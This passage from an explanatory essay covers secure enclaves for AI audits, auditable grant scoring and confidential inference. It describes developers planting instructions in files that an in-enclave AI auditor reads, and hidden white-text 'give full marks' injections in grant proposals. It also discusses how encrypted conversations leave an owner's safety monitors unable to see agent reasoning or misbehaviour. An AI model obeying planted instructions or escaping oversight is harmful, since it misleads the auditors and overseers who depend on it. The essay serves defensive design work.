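A single activation vector of 10,000 two-byte numbers contains 160,000 bits, or 2,000 times that limit, so an auditor who wants to take activations out of the enclave can't have anything like Rowstron's guarantee. But many tests can be done without removing the activations. For example, Casper and colleagues' test for political pandering could train its classifier inside the enclave and release only the classifier's accuracy.

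This suits an auditor who knows what to measure. It is much worse for exploration because researchers must submit their code in advance, as they must in the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves. If a researcher ran thirty exploratory tests and each took 28 minutes, as the 2024 team's five-row test did, the approvals and runs would take 14 hours, with both organisations on the call throughout.

An AI auditor inside the enclave could do some of the exploring, since it can choose its next step without asking anyone. But the developer might try to influence it by planting instructions in the files it reads. Rowstron can't prevent this without making the audit worse. Instead, the system keeps a signed record of everything the auditor reads, so an investigator could later find the planted text.

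The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations that keep models and data confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. An agency with legal authority might get a developer to agree to more than AVERI could.

### Scoring grant applications with a secret rubric

The same tools can help when a model's workings must be hidden from ordinary grant applicants. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. If applicants knew the exact scoring rules, some would tailor their proposals to the model rather than the science. But because the agency is spending public money, a rejected applicant should be able to find out whether the agency followed its own rules.

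In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes fingerprints of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt, but not their contents. When a proposal arrives, the agency records its fingerprint. A program then strips out hidden text, such as an instruction to give full marks written in white on a white page, and logs what it found. The enclave scores the cleaned version and signs a bundle that links the original file, the cleaned text, the model, the rules and the score. A human panel reads the score and makes the decision.

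If an applicant appeals, an independent auditor can check the bundle against the published fingerprints and would detect a swapped model, different rules, an altered proposal or a score changed afterwards. The applicant learns the result of the check without seeing the rules.

Bicakci emphasises that the signed bundle proves only that the approved system produced a score, not that the score was fair. An agency could pass every check while consistently applying rules that favour famous universities. To detect this, an auditor has to read the rules and test the model for bias, which requires ordinary access as well as the bundle. The agency also shouldn't be the only keeper of the published fingerprints, because it could then change which system counts as approved.

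Applicants may still learn something about the rules from who gets funded, much as customers can learn about a model from its answers. An applicant who submits one proposal a year would learn slowly, but a university that submits hundreds and compares the scores might learn faster.

Bicakci describes a design but reports no trial of it. This use of enclaves is more promising than it may sound, because the agency's secret is its scoring rules, which are small and easy to replace, unlike a model's weights. If the rules leak, the agency can write new ones before the next round.

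### When the owner can't read the conversation

An enclave can also hide a customer's conversation from the company that owns the model. This is a form of confidential inference, which means running a trained model in an enclave to protect the model, the customer's data or both. A hospital might want this protection before sending patients' records to the model.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which the customer's laptop creates a fresh key, agrees on a shared secret with the enclave and encrypts messages with that secret. Only the enclave can decrypt them. Google Cloud now uses Intel's and Nvidia's enclave technology to host Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's customers.

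Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between hiding a customer's inputs and outputs from the cloud company and hiding them from the model's owner too. In the stricter version, only the customer and the model can read them. Customers can inspect the enclave's program to check that it doesn't save, copy or log this data.

This gives a hospital excellent privacy, but the model owner's safety team can no longer read the prompts and reasoning it relies on. With this setup, OpenAI's monitor couldn't review an agent's reasoning, and Anthropic couldn't spot thousands of near-identical prompts from copyists. The owner would still see accounts, payments, timing and the amount of traffic, which have helped Anthropic find copyists before, but it would be much less likely to notice a single customer planning an attack or a single agent misbehaving.

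When reasoning traces were encrypted, the owner could still read them because it held the key. Here the owner has given the key away, which shows that a company can be unable to see its model's behaviour even when the model writes everything down honestly.

One remedy is to put the monitor inside the enclave. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an open AI model that runs in an enclave and carries out only the commands that both sides have agreed on, and suggests using it for customers whose data the provider has promised not to keep. The monitor could read each conversation and send the owner only a warning when it found something dangerous. Safety staff would have to decide how to respond to a warning without reading the conversation, unless the customer had agreed to release flagged text.

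Customers need to inspect the monitor's code to be sure that it doesn't leak their conversations, but an attacker can open an account and inspect it too. Hiding parts of the code and proving that those parts can output only a warning might reassure customers without helping attackers, just as AVERI and Google could hide parts of their own code.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for the most dangerous models, even the owner might have no direct access to the weights, from the start of training onwards. That would stop a thief who had taken over an employee's account. It would also mean that the company's interpretability researchers, much like an outside auditor, could study the model only through whatever interface the enclave's designers had built. The paper leaves interpretability research in enclaves out of its scope.
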